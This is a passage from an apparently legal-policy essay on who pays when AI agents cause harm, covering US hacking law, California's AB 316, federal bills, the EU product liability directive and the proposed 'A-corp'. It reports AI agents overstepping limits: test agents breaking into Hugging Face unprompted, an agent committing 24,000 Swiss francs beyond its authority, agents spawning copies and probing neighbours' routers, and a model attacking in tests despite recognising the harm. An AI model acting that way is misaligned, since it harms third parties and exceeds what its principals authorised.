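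A simpler option is a statute that makes deployers liable for their agents' errors without proof of carelessness, as many states do for owners whose cattle stray and trample a neighbour's crops. Nobody in those cases has to decide whether the cow did wrong, and O'Keefe remarks that telling today's AI systems to follow the law is like telling cows to follow it. The statute would still have to define an error.

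Agency law fits developers even less well. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes one scholar's proposal to call developers "shadow principals" because they keep a hidden influence over agents that other people use.

### Hacking without a hacker

The gap is wider in criminal law. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorization. When an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, there may be no person who had that intent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something the law would punish if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable.

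The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) is less pessimistic. It thinks the statute's existing recklessness provision could apply to a company that switches off an AI model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A prosecutor would have to argue that running the test amounted to intending the break-in.

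Victims of hacking can also sue under the statute, typically if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. They have two years from the act or from discovering the damage, with no final cutoff, which suits harm that surfaces late fairly well. However, the statute excludes claims for negligent software design, which victims would often want to bring against a developer.

A 2026 case shows that intent is easier to establish when an agent does what its maker designed it to do. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI agent that can shop for users. In March a federal judge in California found that Amazon would probably win a hacking claim over the agent, and ordered Perplexity to keep it out of customers' Amazon accounts. The agent had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. Perplexity had built the agent to log in to shops and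 knew that Amazon objected, whereas nobody at OpenAI had told its test agents to enter Hugging Face.

### California's AB 316

Companies have sometimes tried to blame their software. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued, as the Canadian tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.

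California's AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, with effect from January 2026. When someone sues over harm they claim an AI caused, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section's definition of AI is broad enough to cover agents.

The defendant keeps every other defence, and can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether others were at fault. Suppose a payroll agent sends a worker's wages to a stranger. The employer cannot argue that the agent chose the account by itself, but it can argue that the worker supplied the wrong number, that the bank made the mistake, or that the employer had taken every reasonable precaution.

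AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create liability, so the worker must still prove that the employer was careless or establish some other ground. If the employer took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails, and the employer doesn't need to argue that the agent acted autonomously. The vicarious liability gap also remains, because the section doesn't attribute an agent's mistake to its deployer. As Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI*, the section leaves open how to divide responsibility between user and developer.

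Courts may also find it hard to separate the forbidden defence from the permitted one about foreseeability, because a defendant who says that nobody could have expected the agent to do this comes close to saying that the agent acted on its own. Much will depend on how broadly a judge frames the question. Few people could foresee that a particular agent would drop a particular field, but anyone who works with agents knows that they sometimes lose data. If courts ask whether the specific error was foreseeable, defendants will still be able to use much of the forbidden defence by presenting it as an argument about foreseeability.

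The section does not address time limits or record-keeping. Californians normally have two years to sue over a personal injury, and that period usually starts no earlier than the injury. Someone hurt years after an agent's mistake may therefore still be able to sue but have little evidence left.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case on automated decisions and agency law is about hiring. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

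Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the main claims continue because the federal discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated applicant screening to Workday. She thought that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers would badly weaken those statutes. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who had applied since September 2020. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

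The case doesn't close the vicarious liability gap, because the "agent" in it is Workday, a company that can owe duties and be sued. The ruling also rests on statutes that mention agents. But the ruling helps people who learn late that software harmed them. A rejected applicant can sue one supplier that still exists instead of tracking down 100 employers, some of which may have closed.

### The White House and the federal bills

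The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argues that existing liability law works better than regulation, according to Stanciuc. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that on 29 September AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm. None of this gives victims a claim that they didn't already have under existing law. Relying on lawsuits also does least about latent harm, because nobody sues over an error that isn't noticed or traced in time.

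Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law is flexible enough to address much of the harm agents cause, but that hacking laws could be limited because they require proof of intent. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks. Ohm also recommended strict liability when a cyber incident involving AI kills or seriously injures someone.

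Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the hacking statute to create criminal and civil liability for developers and for operators, the people who run an agent. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.

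Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc says developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

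The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

| Proposal | Who would answer | Under what standard | For which harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Missing safeguards (developers); knowing of reckless damage (operators) | Hacking |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Liable even with reasonable care | Harm by agents to third parties |
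| AI LEAD Act | Developers, sometimes deployers | Product liability, including careless design | Harm from AI systems |

The two proposals were at an early stage in October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes the Hawley-Murphy bill as introduced, while LaCasse writes only of plans to introduce it. Trahan's proposal was a discussion draft, which invites comments before a formal bill.

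葉's list of the Hawley-Murphy bill's main terms includes no new time limit and no duty to keep logs. If the bill's civil claims followed the existing hacking statute, victims would have two years from discovery to sue. The CLAIM Act's main contribution is its standard of liability, under which a claimant would not have to reconstruct what the developer did years earlier but would still have to connect the harm to the developer's model.

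Other proposals also address record-keeping. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the model's weights and operating data for investigators. If that duty starts only once a company knows about an incident, it has the same weakness as a litigation hold. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidance on deploying agents, including how to keep tamper-proof logs.

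The AI LEAD Act is unusual because its rules take into account whether a defendant can still pay. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer has failed, a victim could therefore continue the case against the deployer.

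Another Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). AB 316 could be among the laws overridden, depending on the draft's final wording.

### Developers without fault

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil argues that AI companies should be held responsible for what their systems do. Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the training and deployment of some advanced systems be treated as abnormally dangerous activities. American courts treat blasting this way, so a company that damages a house with explosives must pay for the damage even if it was careful.

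The best argument for this rule is that it gives developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody has discovered yet. Under negligence, a developer that does what careful developers do has little financial reason to look for anything better. If it must pay for the harm however careful it was, preventing more harm reduces what it owes. It also has a reason not to release a model whose expected harm exceeds its profit.

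Latent harm weakens that incentive. If only one in four people injured by an agent's error connects the injury with the agent and sues, the developer pays for a quarter of the harm. Courts could multiply the damages by four, but they would have to guess what fraction of victims sue, and the few successful claimants would receive far more than they lost. Weil proposes extra damages for a related reason, which is that no company could compensate the victims of a large enough disaster.

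A large developer is the defendant most likely to still exist and have money in ten years. It may still have the model, but it probably knows little about any single task a customer's agent carried out. The victim must also show that the developer's model was involved. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, AI harms should be traceable, though not perfectly, to particular systems and the companies behind them. That is plausible for an intrusion that sets off an alarm within days, but much less so for a missing field that someone notices after the log is gone.

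Some versions of the rule would not cover such errors. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, makes frontier developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm, so an injury to one patient would not qualify. The bill also exempts deployers and end users.

### Deployers as principals

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that humans remain responsible for what AI agents do, and that agents should not become legal persons. They use agency law to work out what people owe one another when they act through them. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in TidBITS' *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, argues that a company that deploys AI should be liable for its inaccurate summaries if it would be liable for the same mistakes by human writers.

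This rule would remove the advantage of replacing a clerk with software and put the cost on the company that could most easily have checked the result.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all these risks. The objection is strong for a shopkeeper who uses an agent as its developer recommends and could not have spotted the error. It is weaker for a company that sells agents' work to others, since judging that work is part of what its customers pay for.

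The deployer usually knows most about the task, but it is also the party most likely to have closed or run out of money. Making it liable for harm that appears late therefore works mainly when it is a large company or has insurance that still pays after it closes. A legislature could adapt the idea in the AI LEAD Act and let victims claim against the developer when the deployer can't pay. The developer would then sometimes pay for a customer's carelessness, but it could set its prices to cover that risk or require customers to have insurance.

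### Dividing liability by control

A third group of scholars would look at who controlled the step that went wrong. Maarten Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) gives control a central role, and Yao develops this approach in detail. If a person uses AI as a simple tool, Yao would apply ordinary product liability rules. If the person sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, a court would ask what the person had authorised. If the agent departs from any plan the person could have endorsed, liability would shift towards the developer.

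In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The man had authorised it to contact people, but probably not to spend that much. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. The developer could have made the agent ask for confirmation, but some users also give their agents vague instructions. A rule that put every loss on one party would not account for the other's part in it.

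Dividing liability by control is probably the fairest approach when the facts are available, but it depends heavily on the agent's log. Yao treats the log as the main evidence of where the agent left its authorised task, and would require developers to build agents that keep one. Without a log, a court may be unable to tell whether a bad instruction or a bad model caused the harm. The victim then loses, or receives only the share owed by whichever defendant still exists. One remedy would be to presume that a company had control if it deleted the log of dangerous work early, but this would help little if the company has also dissolved.

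### The clinic example

In California, AB 316 would prevent the company that moved the clinic's records from blaming its subagent. The patient could probably show that the company was careless not to compare the old and new records, but the company has no money. A claim against either developer would require proof that that developer's model dropped the allergy field. A law like the CLAIM Act might remove the need to show a defect or carelessness, but the patient would still have to say which developer to sue. The Hawley-Murphy bill would not apply, because the subagent had permission to edit the records.

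The clinic may be the best defendant for the patient to sue. Doctors normally ask about allergies before prescribing, and relying on the record alone may have been careless. Suppose a court assigns 20 percent of the fault to the clinic and 80 percent to the dissolved company. Suppose also that the $2 million loss consists of $1.5 million in medical costs and lost earnings and $500,000 for pain and suffering. In California, each defendant at fault can owe all of the financial loss but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. The clinic would owe $1.5 million plus $100,000, and the patient would be $400,000 short.

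## Products that cause harm years later: the European Union's liability directive

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software among the products for whose defects manufacturers are strictly liable. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, say that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

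A European Union directive requires member states to write certain rules into their own law. The liability directive replaces one from 1985, and states may not adopt stricter or more lenient rules unless it allows them to.

### Start date and national laws

The new rules apply to products that a company places on the Union market, or first uses there in its business, after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", while the old rules covered products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers dispute whether that directive covers software.

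Member states have until 9 December to pass laws implementing the directive. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five, including Spain and Greece, with no known progress. Germany published its new act on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

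If a state misses the deadline, a victim there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The state's courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the victim may be able to claim damages from the state for the delay.

### Which harms count

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for work. States may not cap the compensation, whereas the tanker treaties do impose a cap.

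The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, nor does it cover discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner can claim the cost of recovering them, but the directive doesn't let them claim for savings the agent sends to a stranger. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive covers harm to people, not lost money. Victims of such losses must rely on contract law or prove carelessness under national law.

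### Who has to pay

A victim can look for a defendant in this order:

1. The manufacturer of the product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, its importer and its authorised representative in the Union are liable as well. If it has neither, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable.
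3. If the victim can't identify any of these in the Union, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to some online marketplaces.

The second step could matter a lot for AI, since many developers are American or Chinese. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A company can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage, or by excluding liability in its contracts.

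A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Many American states require the victim to describe a better design, but the directive does not. The existence of a better model doesn't prove a defect. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't make an unsafe agent safe. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. California's AB 316 has a similar aim, but under the directive the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

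### Deployers that build their own agents

Someone who makes a product for their own use is also a manufacturer. A deployer that writes an orchestrator, connects it to two developers' models and uses the resulting agent in its business has probably made a product, even if it never sells the agent.

Two hospital cases that the EU's Court of Justice decided under the old directive help to show when a service provider counts as a producer. In Veedfald (2001), a Danish hospital flushed a donor kidney with a defective fluid made by another hospital of the same authority, and the kidney became unusable. The authority could be liable as a producer although it had never sold the fluid. In Dutrueux (2011), a faulty heated mattress burned a 13-year-old patient in a French hospital. The court held that a service provider using another firm's product is not its producer, though national law may still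 hold the provider liable.

A deployer that builds its own agent resembles the Danish authority, and one that uses a ready-made agent resembles the French hospital. Januschewsky thinks that businesses using software only internally don't become manufacturers. That is right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but doubtful for a firm that builds an agent and uses it on its customers' data. It is also unclear how much a deployer must add to a bought agent to make a new one, though a page of instructions is probably too little.

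The maker of the whole agent is liable for its components, so a victim who sues the maker doesn't need to identify the subagent at fault. The developer of a single model has a defence if the defect came from the maker's design or instructions, for example because the orchestrator gave each subagent more records than the model could handle.

The developer of a free and open-source model isn't liable if it released the model outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds that model into a commercial agent is liable for the model's defects.

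Srinivasan doubted that product law could deal with an orchestrator that picks other companies' agents while it works. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a component if it connects the component itself, or authorises or consents to the connection. According to the recitals, merely making a connection possible, or not forbidding it, isn't consent. This protects the maker of a smart speaker whose owner attaches an unsuitable device. It should protect the maker of an orchestrator less, because the maker's own software chooses the other agent and connects to it. No court has decided this yet.

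### Getting evidence and filling the gaps

The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Once the victim has sued and shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile and explain its records in a form the victim can understand. It can ask the court to protect trade secrets, but it can't withhold evidence simply because it is secret.

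If the defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. However, the duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that lawfully deleted an agent's logs years earlier has not refused to disclose them. The court also presumes a defect if a product lacks the means to keep logs that the law requires. That should help with agents covered by the AI Act's log rules, but it concerns only whether a system can record events, not how long anyone keeps the record. The directive leaves national law to decide whether a cloud company that isn't a defendant must hand over its copy of the logs.

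The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The victim then has to show only that the product is likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage, and the defendant must prove otherwise. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and under them victims need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The presumption helps most in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. It may add little in Ireland, where claimants ordinarily need to show only that something is more likely than not. Reed Smith notes that draft laws in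 Finland and Sweden would make the presumption easier to use, which the directive may not allow.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states can remove this defence, and Finland has long done so. Where the defence exists, the standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, including knowledge gained while the manufacturer still controls the product. A developer that keeps updating a model would therefore find it hard to rely on what researchers knew at launch.

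### Ten years from when?

A victim has three years to sue, starting only once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that is liable. The three years have not started for someone who reasonably can't yet tell whose agent altered a record.

Under the stricter longstop limit, the right to compensation ends ten years after the product came onto the market or into service, unless the victim has sued by then. The product is the AI system, and an agent instance is one use of it, so the instance's start and end do not affect the ten-year period.

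Because the ten years run from the system's release, the company can't shorten the period by shutting an instance down, but part of it may be over before the harmful act takes place. Suppose a developer releases a system in January 2028, and an instance makes an error in January 2035 that injures someone in February 2038. The claim expired a month before the injury, even though only three years have passed since the error. The release date also determines which rules apply. If a system came onto the market in November 2026, the old rules normally cover it even if the harmful instance runs in 2030.

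The liability period runs separately for each physical item, so a car built in 2030 has a later deadline than one of the same model built in 2028. Cloud software isn't supplied as separate items, so a victim could argue that each new customer receives a new product, while the developer would count from the first release. The directive defines placing on the market as "the first making available of a product", which doesn't settle whether a new period starts with each customer.

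The ten-year period becomes 25 years if the victim could not sue in time because of "the latency of a personal injury". According to the recitals, this means an injury whose symptoms are shown by medical evidence to be slow to emerge. If a faulty agent sets a radiation machine too high and the patient develops cancer 15 years later, the longer period should apply. It probably doesn't apply when an error goes unnoticed in a database for 11 years and then injures someone within minutes, because the injury itself was not slow to emerge. Many delayed harms from agents are likely to be of this second kind.

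### A model updated every few weeks

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A developer that ships a defective update is therefore liable for it, even if the original model was sound.

Only a substantial modification restarts the ten-year liability period, so an ordinary update does not. If product safety law has no test of its own for the product, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification.

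A system updated every three weeks goes through about 170 updates in ten years. If none is substantial, the right to claim expires ten years after the original launch, though little of the original system may remain. Victims of a defective update released in year nine would have one year to sue, and victims of one released in year eleven would have no claim under the directive. A victim could argue that the updates together produced a new product, but the definition of a substantial modification refers to "a modification", and a developer would want each update judged separately.

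The two conditions also create odd incentives. A manufacturer can make later changes less likely to restart the liability period by listing many possible changes in its first risk assessment. Replacing an agent's model with a safer one may not restart the period either, because the risk has fallen. This is a bigger problem for a records agent that keeps its name for 15 years while its maker changes the underlying model than for models themselves, which developers often replace with separately released successors.

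A deployer can also restart the time limit for claims by substantially modifying an agent outside the manufacturer's control and putting it to use. The deployer then becomes the manufacturer of the modified product, but it isn't liable if it proves that the defect lay in a part it had not changed. A developer that offers customers a way to retrain its model has arguably consented to the change and may remain liable alongside the deployer.

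### When the liable company is gone

The European Union foresaw that a manufacturer might close before its victims appear. Article 8(5) lets member states compensate victims who get nothing because nobody is liable, or because those liable "are insolvent or have ceased to exist". States may use existing schemes for particular sectors or set up new ones, preferably without public money. An industry fund like the one for oil spills would fit this description.

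The word "may" leaves the decision to each state, and no state is known to have created such a scheme for software. None of the national differences Reed Smith describes involves one. Some countries have older schemes that could help in particular cases. The Nordic countries, for instance, compensate many patients for avoidable health care injuries regardless of fault. People injured by an agent outside health care usually have no equivalent scheme.

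The directive also doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance, so the strong claim it gives a victim may be against a company that can't pay. This leaves the judgment-proof problem largely unsolved.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims that product liability doesn't cover. It proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

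The proposal would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made claims easier to prove. A court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system to preserve and disclose evidence, in some cases before the victim sued. If the victim proved a relevant breach of duty, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The rules would have applied to any damage that national fault law compensates, which could have included financial loss and discrimination, and companies could also have claimed compensation.

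Without it, victims of those harms and people injured by a deployer's careless use of a ready-made agent depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof. An early order to preserve evidence would have helped against companies that delete logs, but, like a litigation hold, only once someone suspected an error.

The test intrusions of 2026 revived the debate. The directive would have helped Hugging Face little, because Hugging Face is a company and the intruders were research models under test. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute counted Axel Voss,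 also of the centre-right, among the members who see gaps in the law.

Kokalari's argument is reasonable about preventing harm, but fines under the AI Act go to public authorities rather than to victims. A better argument against reviving the 2022 text is that it would still have required proof of fault, which is often the hardest thing to show once an agent's records are gone.

### The clinic example

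Suppose the migration took place in Germany in 2027, using models released that year. The company built the agent for its own use, so it would probably count as the manufacturer. It would owe the patient the full $2 million, and the patient wouldn't have to prove carelessness or identify which subagent failed. But the company dissolved in 2028, and the directive doesn't make its owner liable.

The patient could sue the two developers as component makers. The logs have been deleted, but the developers might have to disclose tests showing how often their models drop fields. If only one model was prone to dropping fields, a court could presume that its defect caused the injury, and its developer would owe full compensation even if the doctor had also been careless. If both models were prone to it, each developer might face the same presumption, and neither could easily rebut it without the logs.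 If neither model was defective, the claim would fail. The developers would also argue that the real defect was in the company's design, which did not check the migrated records.

The patient, injured in 2030, would have at least until 2033 to sue. Another patient who received the wrong drug in 2038 because of the same missing field would probably be too late, since an allergic reaction emerges quickly. The other 299 patients have no claim unless they are injured. The clinic can't use the directive to recover the cost of restoring the records, because it is a company and uses the data for work.

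## A lasting company for short-lived agents: the A-corp proposal and Argentina's bill

The European directive lets a victim sue the companies that made an AI system, whichever instance caused the harm, but the claim may be worthless if those companies have closed. Three American and Hong Kong scholars have proposed another defendant, a company run by AI agents that would continue to exist after each agent stopped. In 2026 Argentina's government asked its Congress to allow companies run by AI, though with fewer safeguards than the scholars proposed.

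### The home network and two kinds of identity

Arbel and colleagues base their argument on a story about a household whose faster internet connection brings a visit from the FBI. To speed up the connection, an agent called Claude starts 17 copies of itself. It consults a service that uses a rival company's model, while cheap agents based on a third model, Qwen, examine nearby routers. Twenty minutes later, the home assistant offers to show the user the technical details, and the user declines. By the time the FBI arrives, the Qwen agents no longer exist. According to the records, a Claude agent approved one of the connections, but nobody admits running it.

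"Thin" identity links an agent's act to a human who may have to answer for it. Banks establish a similar link when they check who their customers are. In the story, it would mean finding out who ran the unclaimed Claude agent.

"Thick" identity means knowing which agents make up a single actor because they share goals. The paper's example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does. But if both twins are happy as long as either one succeeds, the law has to punish them together, because otherwise Anna could take the punishment while Betty kept the gains. Two agents running on the same model could be in either situation.

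The paper argues that thin identity isn't enough because people can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. A shop may be liable for an employee's crime that it could have prevented, but the law also punishes the employee, who could have prevented it most easily. This argument is about preventing harm, whereas compensating a victim requires only thin identity and a defendant with money.

### How an A-corp would work

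An A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation, is a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. It would work like this:

1. The founder enters the company in a public registry and discloses its human owners. A later sale of the company takes effect only when the registry records it.
2. The company gets a unique number and a pair of digital keys, and the registry publishes the public one.
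3. The founder puts property into the company and gives the private key, which serves as its master key, to a managing agent. That agent can then spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
4. The managing agent issues limited tokens to subagents. One token might let a subagent inspect network settings without changing them, and another might let it spend up to $100. Tokens can expire, and the manager can withdraw them.
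5. A subagent presents its token when it deals with a bank or another business, which checks the signature and the limits. A request outside those limits fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.

The tokens resemble the signed delegations that can link an agent to its deployer, but their legal effect is new. Any act under the company's certificate would be the company's own act. An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by arguing that an employee was acting outside the scope of their job. An A-corp couldn't argue this about a subagent, because the law would not recognise the subagent as a separate actor.

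This rule could also close the gap in vicarious liability that O'Keefe described, because an A-corp would be a legal person with its own duties, and a subagent's mistake would count as the A-corp's act. A court would still have to decide how much care to expect from a company that acts through AI agents.

An A-corp would outlast its agents as an ordinary company outlasts its staff. If the household's agents had worked for an A-corp and used its tokens, investigators could have traced the tokens to the master key and then found the owner in the registry. They could have done this even though the Qwen agents had stopped, and regardless of how many there had been.

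*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* addresses the opposite problem, an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper would treat such an agent like a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. This could work for an agent that is still running and has money. A subagent that ran for 40 minutes leaves nothing to seize, so making each instance a legal person would not help its victims. The A-corp proposal avoids this problem by leaving the property with the company.

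Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to use A-corps voluntarily. A bank can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no such choice. Some businesses would also rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore argue that the law should eventually require an A-corp for any agent that acts in public, and require businesses to check its credentials. A business that failed to check might share the liability. A milder version would apply only in high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

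### Whether agents would respond to a company's losses

The proposal assumes that a court can influence agents by taking their company's money. An agent needs resources, above all computing power, whatever its goal. If an A-corp has to pay damages, its agents have fewer resources. The managing agent therefore has a reason to avoid causing harm, even if it has no feelings, no fear of punishment and no regard for the law.

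The same reason should make the manager careful about its subagents. Suppose an instance of Claude holds the master key and has to book a flight to Istanbul. Another instance, told to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks to help. The first instance might let the second research taxis to the airport but not buy plane tickets. Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agent, and their A-corps will waste money and eventually close. The surviving A-corps should be those whose agents work towards compatible goals.

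This is plausible for an agent that runs a business for years, but less so when harm is latent. Damages that a court awards in five years give a manager little reason to be careful if its task ends next week. Competition may even favour careless companies for a while, because skipping checks lowers their costs until the claims arrive. If the owner closes the company before then, the claims never affect its success.

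There is also little evidence on how agents respond to the risk of losing money. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. A real task is a harder test, because the agent has to think of the legal risk unprompted, perhaps after hours of other work. In the British experiments with Mythos 5, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked when it continued the task. Those experiments concerned harm to others and not the agent's own resources, so they don't refute the theory, but they suggest that a model may ignore a consequence while working that it would recognise if asked.

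An A-corp could still be useful even if its agents ignored every penalty, because it could pay the people they harmed as long as it had enough money or insurance.

### Limited liability and thinly funded shells

The humans who own an A-corp would normally have limited liability. They could still be personally liable for their own negligence or for ordering something unlawful, and courts could pierce the corporate veil in cases of fraud or inadequate funding. Arbel and colleagues give two reasons for limiting liability. First, making owners pay more would not prevent harm that they had no practical way to stop. Second, limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps instead of running agents anonymously. Arbel and colleagues are open to stricter rules, including unlimited liability, if experience shows a need.

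Owners might set up a separate A-corp for every instance, so that each had almost nothing to lose. The paper argues that registering and funding so many companies would be expensive and would get in the way of their work. It gives the example of the telephone company AT&T, which has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers.

AT&T is a poor comparison, though, because a phone call with a customer rarely causes a ruinous loss. Businesses have often split themselves up when one accident could ruin them, as with Carlton's taxi companies and the single-ship companies.

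Suppose an owner with $100,000 takes on 100 unrelated jobs, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 million loss. If one A-corp holds all the money and does all the jobs, there is a 63 percent chance of losing the whole $100,000, so the owner's expected loss is about $63,000. If the owner instead uses 100 A-corps with $1,000 each, the expected loss is only $1,000. Splitting the business would save the owner money even if each registration cost $300, or $30,000 in all. A victim would then collect $1,000 instead of as much as $100,000.

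Courts could pierce the corporate veil of such tiny companies, and Arbel and colleagues want judges to be tough on owners who manipulate the corporate form. But they set no minimum for an A-corp's funds and don't require insurance. They expect businesses to refuse important deals with an A-corp that looks too poor to pay damages. This protects customers, who can choose whether to deal with the A-corp, but not strangers it harms.

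### Early closure and acts without a certificate

A registry would not stop an owner from closing an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner who doesn't want an agent to spend the company's money on its own goals might take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up. They think the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to keep it going. The owner of a company formed for a single contract has much less reason to do so.

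A victim who came forward after an A-corp had closed would depend on ordinary dissolution law. The registry would help a little by identifying the owner. It would help much more if the law also required insurance that covered such late claims. A compulsory A-corp registry could enforce that requirement by activating a company's keys only after an insurer had confirmed its cover, much as the drilling licence in Texas enforced a similar requirement.

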